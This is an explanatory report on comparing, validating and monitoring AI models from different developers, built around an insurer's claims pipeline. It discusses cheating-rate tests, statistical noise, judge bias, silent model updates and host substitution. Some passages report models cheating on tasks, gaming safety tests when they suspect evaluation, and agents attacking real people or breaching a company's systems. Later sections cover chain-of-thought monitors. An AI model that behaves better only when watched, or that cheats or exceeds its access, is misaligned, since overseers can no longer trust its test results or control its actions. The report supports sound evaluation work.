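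The choice of test also affects the ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering by three points on the same kind of index. The best of several models may still not be good enough. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

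### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is one of the broader attempts to run the same safety tests on different developers' models, covering 78 model releases and 17 sets of tests. In its cheating test, agents carry out ordinary tasks that they could also complete dishonestly. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The 0.8% and 62.8% used in the earlier traffic calculation are the lowest and highest scores among the 20 models tested.

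Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This is an advantage over public tests, which a model may have seen before. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario resembles real work or whether the judge was right to call something cheating.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells security testing and protective software for AI systems and gains when buyers worry about unprotected models. The tracker lists results for a version of the Nemotron model under Gray Swan's own Cygnet brand, so the company is grading its own product. Developers have a stake in the results too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanied the model, mentions that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a log of changes, which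 is more than many evaluators do. A general wish to make models look risky would also inflate all the scores more than it would change their order. Favouring particular clients could change the order, and this is hard for outsiders to rule out because some test items are private.

#### How large a difference has to be

Some of the differences in the table of results are too small to distinguish from chance. A model may behave differently when it repeats the same scenario, and it might have done better or worse on a different set of 25 scenarios.

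For the repeated runs, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of a cheating rate p over N runs is at most about

√(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error from the choice of scenarios is s / √25, or s / 5, where s is the standard deviation of the model's rates across the 25 scenarios. More runs of the same scenarios don't remove this error. If a model always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23, its average is 8%, s is about 28 points, and the standard error is 5.5 points no matter how many times each scenario is run.

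A common rule treats a gap between two models as real if it exceeds twice the combined standard error, 2√(e₁² + e₂²), where e₁ and e₂ are the models' standard errors. The table applies this rule to four pairs, assuming 40 runs per scenario, or 1,000 per model. The last column assumes each model's cheating is concentrated in as few scenarios as possible, which is close to a worst case.

| Pair | Gap in points | Gap needed on these 25 scenarios | Gap needed on new scenarios, worst case |
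|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 10.6 | 3.0 | 19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.0 | 3.1 | 19 |

The gap between the two OpenAI models is noise. Confirming a difference of 0.3 points would take about 8,400 runs of each model. Astra clearly cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon on Gray Swan's scenarios, but whether it would also cheat less on a new set depends on how Neon's cheating is spread across scenarios. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash easily passes every version of the rule.

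A ranking of 20 models also contains 190 pairs, so the rule would flag about nine of them as different even if all 20 models were equally honest. The insurer can use the tracker to avoid models near the bottom, but it shouldn't choose between two models near the top on this evidence.

### When models suspect a test

Even with matching conditions and many runs, a comparison assumes that the models take the test in the same way, and many models now notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

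A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect by looking inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

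How two models compare on a test can depend on whether they are told it is a test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 therefore cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. A hypothetical third model that cheated in 20% of runs either way would do better than Fable 5.2 without the line and worse with it. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because the work took only a couple of days and used an obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

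Suspecting a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

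These findings are more compatible than they first appear, because the line in peralice's experiment both announced a test and stated that it measured behaviour. The distortion in a comparison probably comes from models guessing what the evaluator wants, and models from different developers may guess differently. Their tendency to guess also changes quickly. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. A comparison of American and Chinese models made in early 2026 may therefore have favoured or penalized one side in a way that a repeat in June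 would not.

An evaluator can measure part of the problem by running each model with and without a statement of the test's purpose and publishing both results. A model whose behaviour hardly changes gives more trustworthy scores, even if they are worse. Bad behaviour counts as evidence with or without the statement. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that attacked real people during a cybersecurity test and often reasoned, on poor grounds, that they were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour shouldn't be given the same weight,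 because a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to behave well.

### AI judges and their relatives

Evaluators also have to decide whether each run was a success, a failure or a case of cheating. With thousands of transcripts to read, they often give the job to another model, whose developer may compete with the developer of the model being graded.

Early studies found that models used as judges often favoured their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to be sure that this was bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model could recognize its own text, the more it preferred that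 text. A familiar style may be enough to cause this preference, even when the answers are unlabelled.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judge models also favoured models trained on text they had generated. Developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, sometimes from another company, so choosing a judge from a third developer doesn't guarantee impartiality.

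Newer models may be less biased judges. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told, though even that small a difference could decide a close contest. The test measures only the effect of the label, and a judge could ignore the label and still prefer Claude's style.

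The insurer can check for bias by having adjusters grade a sample of each model's work. Suppose the AI judge gives B an average of 8.4 and a candidate 8.1, while the adjusters give both 8.0. The judge's scores are then 0.4 points too high for B and 0.1 too high for the candidate, which accounts for all of B's lead. Without the adjusters' grades, the insurer couldn't tell favouritism from accurate grading, because a strong model's own answers may really be better.

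Judges also make mistakes that are unrelated to model family. When peralice skimmed runs that the graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in its explanations differed slightly from those in its code. A judge that reads only a model's account of its work will favor the model with the most convincing explanation. For B, the judge needs the invoice and the policy as well as B's explanation.

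### From a two-company exercise to government tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

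Neither company's models did better on every test. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at putting the operator's instructions above a user's, but they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more errors. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. An insurer whose staff can look up the missing answers would prefer the refusals, but a service with nobody to take over might not.

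OpenAI said that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better. The tests had the same weakness, since each company had developed its tests while working on its own models. The exercise was still valuable because each company was testing a rival's models and had no reason to flatter them. The models tested are now several generations old. Developers also continue to make comparisons on their own. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that the model shows more aligned behaviour than other developers' models, but this deserves less weight than the same finding from a competitor.

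Shared software makes this kind of testing easier. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit in which a test consists of a set of tasks, a harness and a scoring method. An evaluator can run the same test on another developer's model by changing the model's name, and a companion collection offers ready-made tests. Inspect covers many of the conditions in the table, as long as evaluators publish their settings. It doesn't settle the ARC-AGI-3 argument, because someone still has to decide whether the harness should keep a model's private reasoning.

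Government institutes have also tested models together. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, began with a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In its third exercise, published in July 2025, Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and the UK led tests of cybersecurity. These exercises were mainly about agreeing on methods across countries and languages, so they are of limited use to a buyer choosing a model. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

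In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models against American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Differences this large are hard to explain as noise, but they may partly reflect the filters that closed models can have and downloaded ones lack. The comparison is the right one for a deployer choosing between a closed model and a downloaded one, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model better. The Commerce Department also has an interest in the result, because it promotes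 American AI abroad.

CAISI later also evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro, and Moonshot has released newer versions of Kimi, so people shouldn't base decisions about using these newer models on the 2025 figures.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, the incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated. eWeek counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. That alone doesn't show that Mythos 5 was worse than the other models, because the comparison also depends on how many runs each model had. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, but by 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating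 dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes were necessary, but they also altered the test conditions. A model tested in October with restricted internet access may score lower on cyberattacks than an equally capable one tested in June, so AISI would have to test the older model again to compare the two.

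## Whether test results hold when models are combined, replaced or updated

Suppose the insurer has compared several models on its own past claims and picked one to replace B. Its test results are evidence only that the configuration it tested is fit for a particular use. A configuration consists of a model version, its prompt, its tools and the rest of its harness. The insurer can test whether a configuration wrongly decides fewer than 1% of water damage claims, but "Model B is safe" is too vague to test, and nobody could tell when it had stopped being true.

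A change to any part can void the result.

| Part | Example of a change | What the old test no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer replaces B with a newer version | Whether the answers still fit the format that the insurer's code accepts |
| Prompt | Staff add "be generous to long-standing customers" | Whether B still refuses claims that the policy excludes |
| Tools | B gains the ability to email policyholders | Whether B promises money before C has reviewed the claim |
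| Harness | New code trims long policies to save money | Whether B sees an exclusion on the last page |
| Use | The insurer starts sending B storm damage claims | How B decides storm claims |

A newer model can be better overall and still fail in an old harness. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude versions, in which Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. If B's replacement also wrapped its output in extra data, the insurer's code would reject correct decisions because of their format.

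### Picking the safest model

Choosing the best performer from many candidates can also make its error rate look lower than it is. Suppose ten models each wrongly decide 5% of claims, and the insurer tests each on its own random sample of 100 claims. There is a 72% chance that at least one model makes two errors or fewer by luck. The insurer would pick that model and expect an error rate of 2% at most, when the true rate is 5%.

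Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much choosing a model in hindsight understates harm. They used published HELM Safety results for 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, and counted a response as harmful if either of two AI judges did. They divided the requests into five parts, keeping each category whole, and scored models on one part at a time. For each part, they compared the model that did best on it (the hindsight choice) with the model that did best on the other four (the honest choice). A deployer could know only the results on those four parts beforehand.

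| Candidate models | Harm rate of the hindsight choice | Harm rate of the honest choice | Understatement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 9.7 |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 11.3 |

Even the safest of the 44 models gave harmful responses to 3.3% of the 393 requests. The table shows zero because, for each of the five parts, at least one model happened to give no harmful responses, and the hindsight method picked such a model.

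New kinds of request cause most of the gap. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that the same categories could appear on both sides, the understatement fell to 0.3 points with two candidates and about 3 points with 44. An insurer that chooses a model by testing it on burst-pipe claims will probably get the performance it expects on similar claims, but it could badly misjudge how the model will handle claims from the first big storm.

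The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. It was large on only one of the seven collections of safety tests that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. With all 44 models, the understatement was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either judge called it harmful, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. With two candidates, removing the copyright requests also cut the difference between the two ways of splitting from 4.1 points to 1.1. Bhatti and Vaddina both work at Quantiphi Analytics, which sells AI services. They credit Shihab and colleagues with an earlier proof that choosing a model in hindsight overstates its accuracy, and statisticians have known the general problem for decades as the optimizer's curse. Nobody else seems to have measured the size of the effect for harm.

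A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Similarly, the insurer could have a model that almost never pays a fraudulent claim because it sends so many honest ones to adjusters.

If no single model is safest for everything, the insurer could use a router that predicts which model will handle each request most safely. Routing helped little in Bhatti and Vaddina's tests with unfamiliar categories. Compared with the honest choice, the router lowered average harm by 0.7 points with two candidates and 3.1 points with 44, but the median gain was zero. In 91% of cases with two candidates, it sent every request to the model that the honest choice would have used. When they split the requests at random, the router did better and on average beat the hindsight choice. Safety routing may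 therefore be worthwhile for a business whose requests hardly change, but an insurer faces new kinds of claims when it most needs the system to work.

### When every model passes and the system fails

The insurer could choose each of its models well and still get a bad system. Suppose A records 97% of claims correctly, B correctly decides 97% of the claims that A recorded correctly, and C catches 80% of B's mistakes. All three have passed their tests. If C also caught 80% of A's mistakes, only 1.2% of claims would end in an error.

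But C sees only A's record and B's proposal, not the invoice or the photographs. If A records that a pipe burst on 3 May when the invoice shows it had leaked since March, B will correctly approve the claim on that record, and C will agree. If every such mistake leads to a wrong decision, all of A's 3% get through, along with about 0.6% from B. The system's error rate is then 3.6%, three times the rate estimated from the separate tests. The insurer would discover this only by testing the whole chain, from the invoice to the payment.

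Models can also do more in combination with other software than they can alone. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a developer's tests before release cannot cover everything a model will be able to do, because some of its ability comes from outside it. A user can let the model use more computing power on each question, build tools and software around it, or give it assets the developer never had, such as restricted data. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

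Goemans and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than measurements, and they concede that most systems built on leading models don't extend what AI can do. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators looked beyond model developers. The argument still applies to the insurer on a smaller scale. B's developer never tested B with this insurer's policy database and email account, so the developer cannot know whether B would send one policyholder's medical details to another, and the insurer has to test that itself.

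### Changing models in the middle of a task

When B stops answering halfway through a claim, D may have to continue a conversation that B began. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a switch in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. Most of them work at NatWest, a bank that uses models but doesn't sell them. Using nine models from several developers, they had one model write every answer in a conversation except the last, and another write the last. They compared the result with a conversation that the second model had written alone.

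On a test in which instructions about format and wording accumulate over three turns, switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, compared with about four expected by chance. The effect depended on the order of the models. GPT-5 nano did 13 points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier answers, apparently because a good first model sets a pattern that a weaker one can follow. Sonnet did 3.5 points worse after GPT-5 nano, a drop small enough to be chance.

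In the other test, the model answered questions about a passage it could see throughout. Switching models still raised or lowered scores by up to about four points out of 100. Khraishi and colleagues think the second model sometimes stays consistent with the first model's answers instead of going back to the passage. Similarly, D might repeat B's misreading of a date even though D has the invoice.

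An organisation with nine models would need 72 tests to cover every switch. Khraishi and colleagues found that a simple sum gives a fair estimate:

effect of a switch ≈ overall average + influence of the first model + sensitivity of the second

This needs only 17 separate numbers, and it explained 70% of the variation on one test and 74% on the other. But a model's sensitivity on one test was only weakly correlated with its sensitivity on the other (about 0.2), so the insurer would have to measure sensitivity on claims.

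Switching models matters more in long tasks. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran coding agents 58,000 times, including runs that switched between a cheap and an expensive model from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full history, the pair solved 69.2%, at $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved as many tasks as Opus alone and cost $0.90 per task, including the cost of the Haiku run.

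Opus did better, solving 72.4% of the tasks, when it received Haiku's edited files without the history of how Haiku had produced them. But when Haiku took over from Opus, it did better with the history, solving 65.6% of the tasks rather than 60.9%. The GPT models showed the same pattern. *AgentBaton* (2026), which tested models from different developers, also found that the best way to pass on the work depends on the direction of the switch. It suggests that hidden reasoning may matter too, because some developers conceal their models' reasoning, so the next model cannot read it.

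If D is weaker than B, B's notes will probably help it, though D may also copy B's mistakes. A claim takes only minutes to process, so the insurer could have D start again from the invoice and the policy. The insurer can test both approaches on a few hundred half-finished claims. Either way, D needs a list of what B has already done, or the policyholder may get two different letters.

### Updates without notice

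A model can also change without the insurer noticing. In September 2025, and again a year later, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university in the pitch. Taken together, the nine preferences Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, partly because the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered. Facchini also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only how it runs the model.

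The result was clearer for Claude Fable 5.1, whose preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. Every model Facchini tested showed the preference, but a September measurement of its size in Claude Fable 5.1 would have been wrong by October.

Replacing a model can shift a problem to something the old test doesn't measure. DeepSeek's V3.1 funded founders from elite universities about 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, V4 Pro, the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points. A test that compared only the amounts would have shown the bias shrinking.

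Some changes are public but easy to miss. Google's changelog records that since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been no better, but a deployer that had validated only that model would now be using one it had never tested.

Developers give different amounts of notice before shutting down a model, and they don't always give as much as they promised. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models but gave three for GPT-4.1, which it scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027. Mistral also promised six months and gave three for one of its models. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model.

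Asking for a dated version still helps, because it prevents the most obvious substitutions, but customers have to take the developer's word for which model they are getting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found none that let outsiders verify that the model being served is the one described in its safety report. It found a better arrangement at the host Replicate, which labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that nothing has changed.

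In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheap way to detect when the model behind an API has changed. A model calculates a probability for every token it might produce next, and some APIs return the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and record the probabilities. Because the values fluctuate, they repeat this several times and compare the averages with earlier ones. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

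They used it to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a particular model) for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned probabilities. The alarm also cannot distinguish a new model from new computer chips, so the insurer would mainly use it to decide when to repeat its own tests.

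### The same model from different hosts

Hosts run the same published model in different ways. Many store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change the model's answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differ in speed and in how much text they let the model process at once. According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), the same model's quality varies between hosts depending on the task and drifts over time. A deployer should therefore treat switching hosts as a change of configuration.

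When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, it also published tests that customers can run on any host and compare with scores from Moonshot's own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that releasing a model openly is "only half the battle" and that the other half is making it run correctly elsewhere. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits if customers distrust other hosts, but anyone can repeat its tests.

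A dishonest host could also answer some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a way to detect this from the text alone. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how unlikely each of the host's answers is under that copy. An honest host's settings may make all the answers somewhat less likely, so the method adjusts for that before counting the answers that are still unusually unlikely.

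On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a host used a substitute model for 10% of its answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. It did much worse in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's platform with ordinary settings. The method caught that substitute only 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The researchers mixed in the substitutes themselves, so these results don't show how often hosts cheat.

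An auditor without a copy of the model can compare hosts with each other. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit that put 96 questions with one-word answers to 104 endpoints, four times each, and compared each endpoint's answers with those from other hosts of the same model. The audit cost $7.20 in total. Reduced precision can be harder to detect than a different model, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that successful detection depends on both the model and the questions.

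The insurer avoids these problems with its downloaded model A, but it cannot run genuine copies of B, C and D for comparison. It can use the probability alarm if their interfaces allow it, and otherwise it has to repeat its own tests.

### A procedure for replacing model B

The following procedure uses illustrative numbers to show how the steps fit together. It assumes that the insurer handles 1,000 claims a week and that an adjuster needs 15 minutes to check each one.

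In the first week, staff record the exact configuration they plan to use, including the dated model version, the prompt, the tools, the harness code and the host. They also record the old B's configuration so that they can restore it. They set the thresholds before anyone sees a result. A serious error means paying a claim that the policy excludes or refusing a valid one. The new configuration must have a serious error rate below 1%, refer no more than 5% of claims to adjusters, and never try to open medical records. Staff should run the same test on the old B. If it fails too, either the thresholds are unrealistic or the insurer has a problem that a new model may not solve.

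Staff spend the next two weeks testing on 1,600 past claims that adjusters have rechecked. The insurer keeps these claims private and ensures that its contracts forbid developers to train on them. Staff use 600 of the claims to choose between candidates and adapt the prompt. They should first run the new model with the old prompt, because *AI Assurance* (2026) identifies changing both at once as the riskiest kind of change. They keep the other 1,000 for a single final test. Only this second group includes storm claims, so that staff can see how the chosen model handles claims unlike those used to select it. If the model fails, the insurer needs fresh claims to test the next candidate, or it will again risk picking a model that scored well by luck.

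With 1,000 claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1% only if it finds four or fewer such errors. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test more often than not, so the insurer may want a larger test set if checking more claims is cheaper than rejecting a good model.

Staff also need to know where the new model differs from the old one. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh set of unfamiliar cases, and measuring

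D = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

If the old and new models choose different outcomes on 80 of the 1,000 claims, the disagreement rate is 8%, and staff read those 80. This rate doesn't count differences within an outcome. If one model pays $4,000 and the other pays $14,000, both have chosen "pay", so the insurer should compare the amounts separately. As Khraishi and colleagues recommend, staff should also have the new model continue some conversations that the old model B started, and have model D continue some that the new model started.

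For the next two weeks, the new model runs in parallel on live claims, but only the old B's proposals are used. If the two models disagree on 8% of 2,000 claims, adjusters review those 160 claims. They should also review about 200 claims on which the models agree, because both may be wrong. A parallel trial tests the new model on current claims, which past claims can't fully represent, but it can't show how policyholders would reply to the new model's letters.

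An insurer can test a new model in a limited release. For four weeks, the model handles one claim in eight, chosen at random so that staff don't give it only easy ones. Adjusters check all 500 of its decisions before the insurer pays any money. If the insurer stops the release at the tenth serious error, it has about a 93% chance of stopping a model whose true rate of serious errors is 3%, but only about a 3% chance of stopping one whose rate is 1%.

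The old B stays ready throughout, and staff should practise switching back to it before the release begins. The insurer also needs a rule for claims that the new model has begun processing when staff switch back, such as sending them all to adjusters. Switching back is possible only while the old model is still available. The procedure takes nine weeks, which fits within the three months' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 but is three days longer than Anthropic's 60 days. The insurer should therefore have a tested replacement before it receives notice. Otherwise, its only fallback after the shutdown is D or its own staff.

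Most of the cost is labour. Checking the past claims takes 400 hours, the parallel trial 90 and the limited release 125. Writing down the configuration and setting the thresholds might take another 40, for a total of about 655. Running all 1,600 past claims once costs only $96, if each claim uses 20,000 tokens at $3.00 per million. A second replacement would cost less because most of the checked claims could be reused to choose between candidates. Nine weeks is too long to spend on every small change to a prompt, and under pressure staff may skip the procedure altogether. A reasonable compromise is to run only the past claims after a small change, and to repeat the full procedure when the model, its tools or its use changes.

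Some dangers would go undetected even if a model passed every stage. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 claims has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. If the adjusters who checked the past claims share a mistaken reading of the policy, a model will score better for making the same mistake. A model may also behave better when its inputs suggest a test than it does afterwards, although the parallel trial is harder to identify as a test because its claims are real.

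The procedure also cannot detect updates made after it ends. To detect those, the insurer can rerun 200 of the past claims every week and count how many outcomes change. It should first run them twice on the same day, because a model may decide the same claim differently without any update. If 2 outcomes change between those two runs and 12 change the following week, staff should find out why before the new model decides many more claims.

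## Monitoring models from different developers

After validation, the insurer needs monitors to notice problems in live claims. Model C is already one, because it reviews B's proposals. The insurer could add others, such as a program that looks for unusual payments or adjusters who read a sample of cases.

How well a monitor works depends partly on the model it watches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more widely, as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The wider definition suits the insurer better because it covers honest mistakes, and B is more likely to misread a date than to sabotage a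 claim.

A well-behaved model can still be hard to monitor, and a buyer who looks only at cheating rates would miss this. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example.

Access to agents' reasoning can matter a great deal in an emergency. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such conclusions are easier to reach in hindsight, when the analyst knows what to look for. OpenAI could do the analysis because it had its own agents' reasoning, which a customer might not have had.

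### What a deployer can see

Suppose B approves a burst-pipe claim without checking the policy. Four kinds of evidence could reveal this.

B's actions are its tool calls, and the log would contain no policy lookup. Its output is the proposal, which might look normal. Its reasoning text, often called its chain of thought, is what it writes while working towards an answer, and might include the remark that this is probably a standard policy. Its internal activity is the numbers the network computes as it works, and a small program called a probe can learn to recognize patterns in them. Some companies have started to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods of analyzing internal activity are still experimental.

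| Evidence | Through the developer's interface | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Everything done with the deployer's own tools; for tools on the developer's servers, only what the developer reports | Everything |
| Outputs | Everything | Everything |
| Reasoning text | All of it, a summary or nothing | Everything the model writes |
| Internal activity | Usually nothing | Everything, if the deployer has the software and skills to read it |

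Access to reasoning text varies most between developers. ARC Prize describes the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as hidden, while Yan and colleagues collected reasoning from models by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (the GLM models). For Anthropic and Google, published research is a poor guide to what customers get. The OwlSight tests include stored reasoning from three Claude models, but all three are old. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a government tester may have more access than a customer.

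The insurer can find out what each interface returns by sending it a few past claims. It should also ask each developer in writing whether the returned reasoning text is the model's full reasoning or a summary, because the two can look alike. The answer may change with the next version, so this check belongs in the procedure for replacing a model.

Reasoning text is worth some effort to get. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that when models "think" in human language, monitors can look for an intention to misbehave. It also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may not remain available. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) found that in practical settings, monitors did better when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. If B's interface returns its reasoning and D's doesn't, the insurer's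 monitoring will get worse whenever D takes over.

### How a common event record works

Before any monitor can compare B with D, the insurer needs records of both in the same form. OpenTelemetry, a free standard for recording what software does, has a format for this. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one piece of work with a start time, an end time and labelled fields. The spans for one claim together form a trace. A flooded-kitchen claim would produce one like this:

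1. The claims software starts a trace and gives it an identifier.
2. The call to model A creates a span. Its fields include the type of operation, the model and the number of tokens.
3. The identifier travels with the claim to the next service, so the span for B joins the same trace.
4. When B looks up the policy, the lookup gets its own span, which names B's span as its parent.
5. If B times out, the failed call stays in the trace, and the call to D gets a span with D's name.
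6. C's review and the payment complete the trace.

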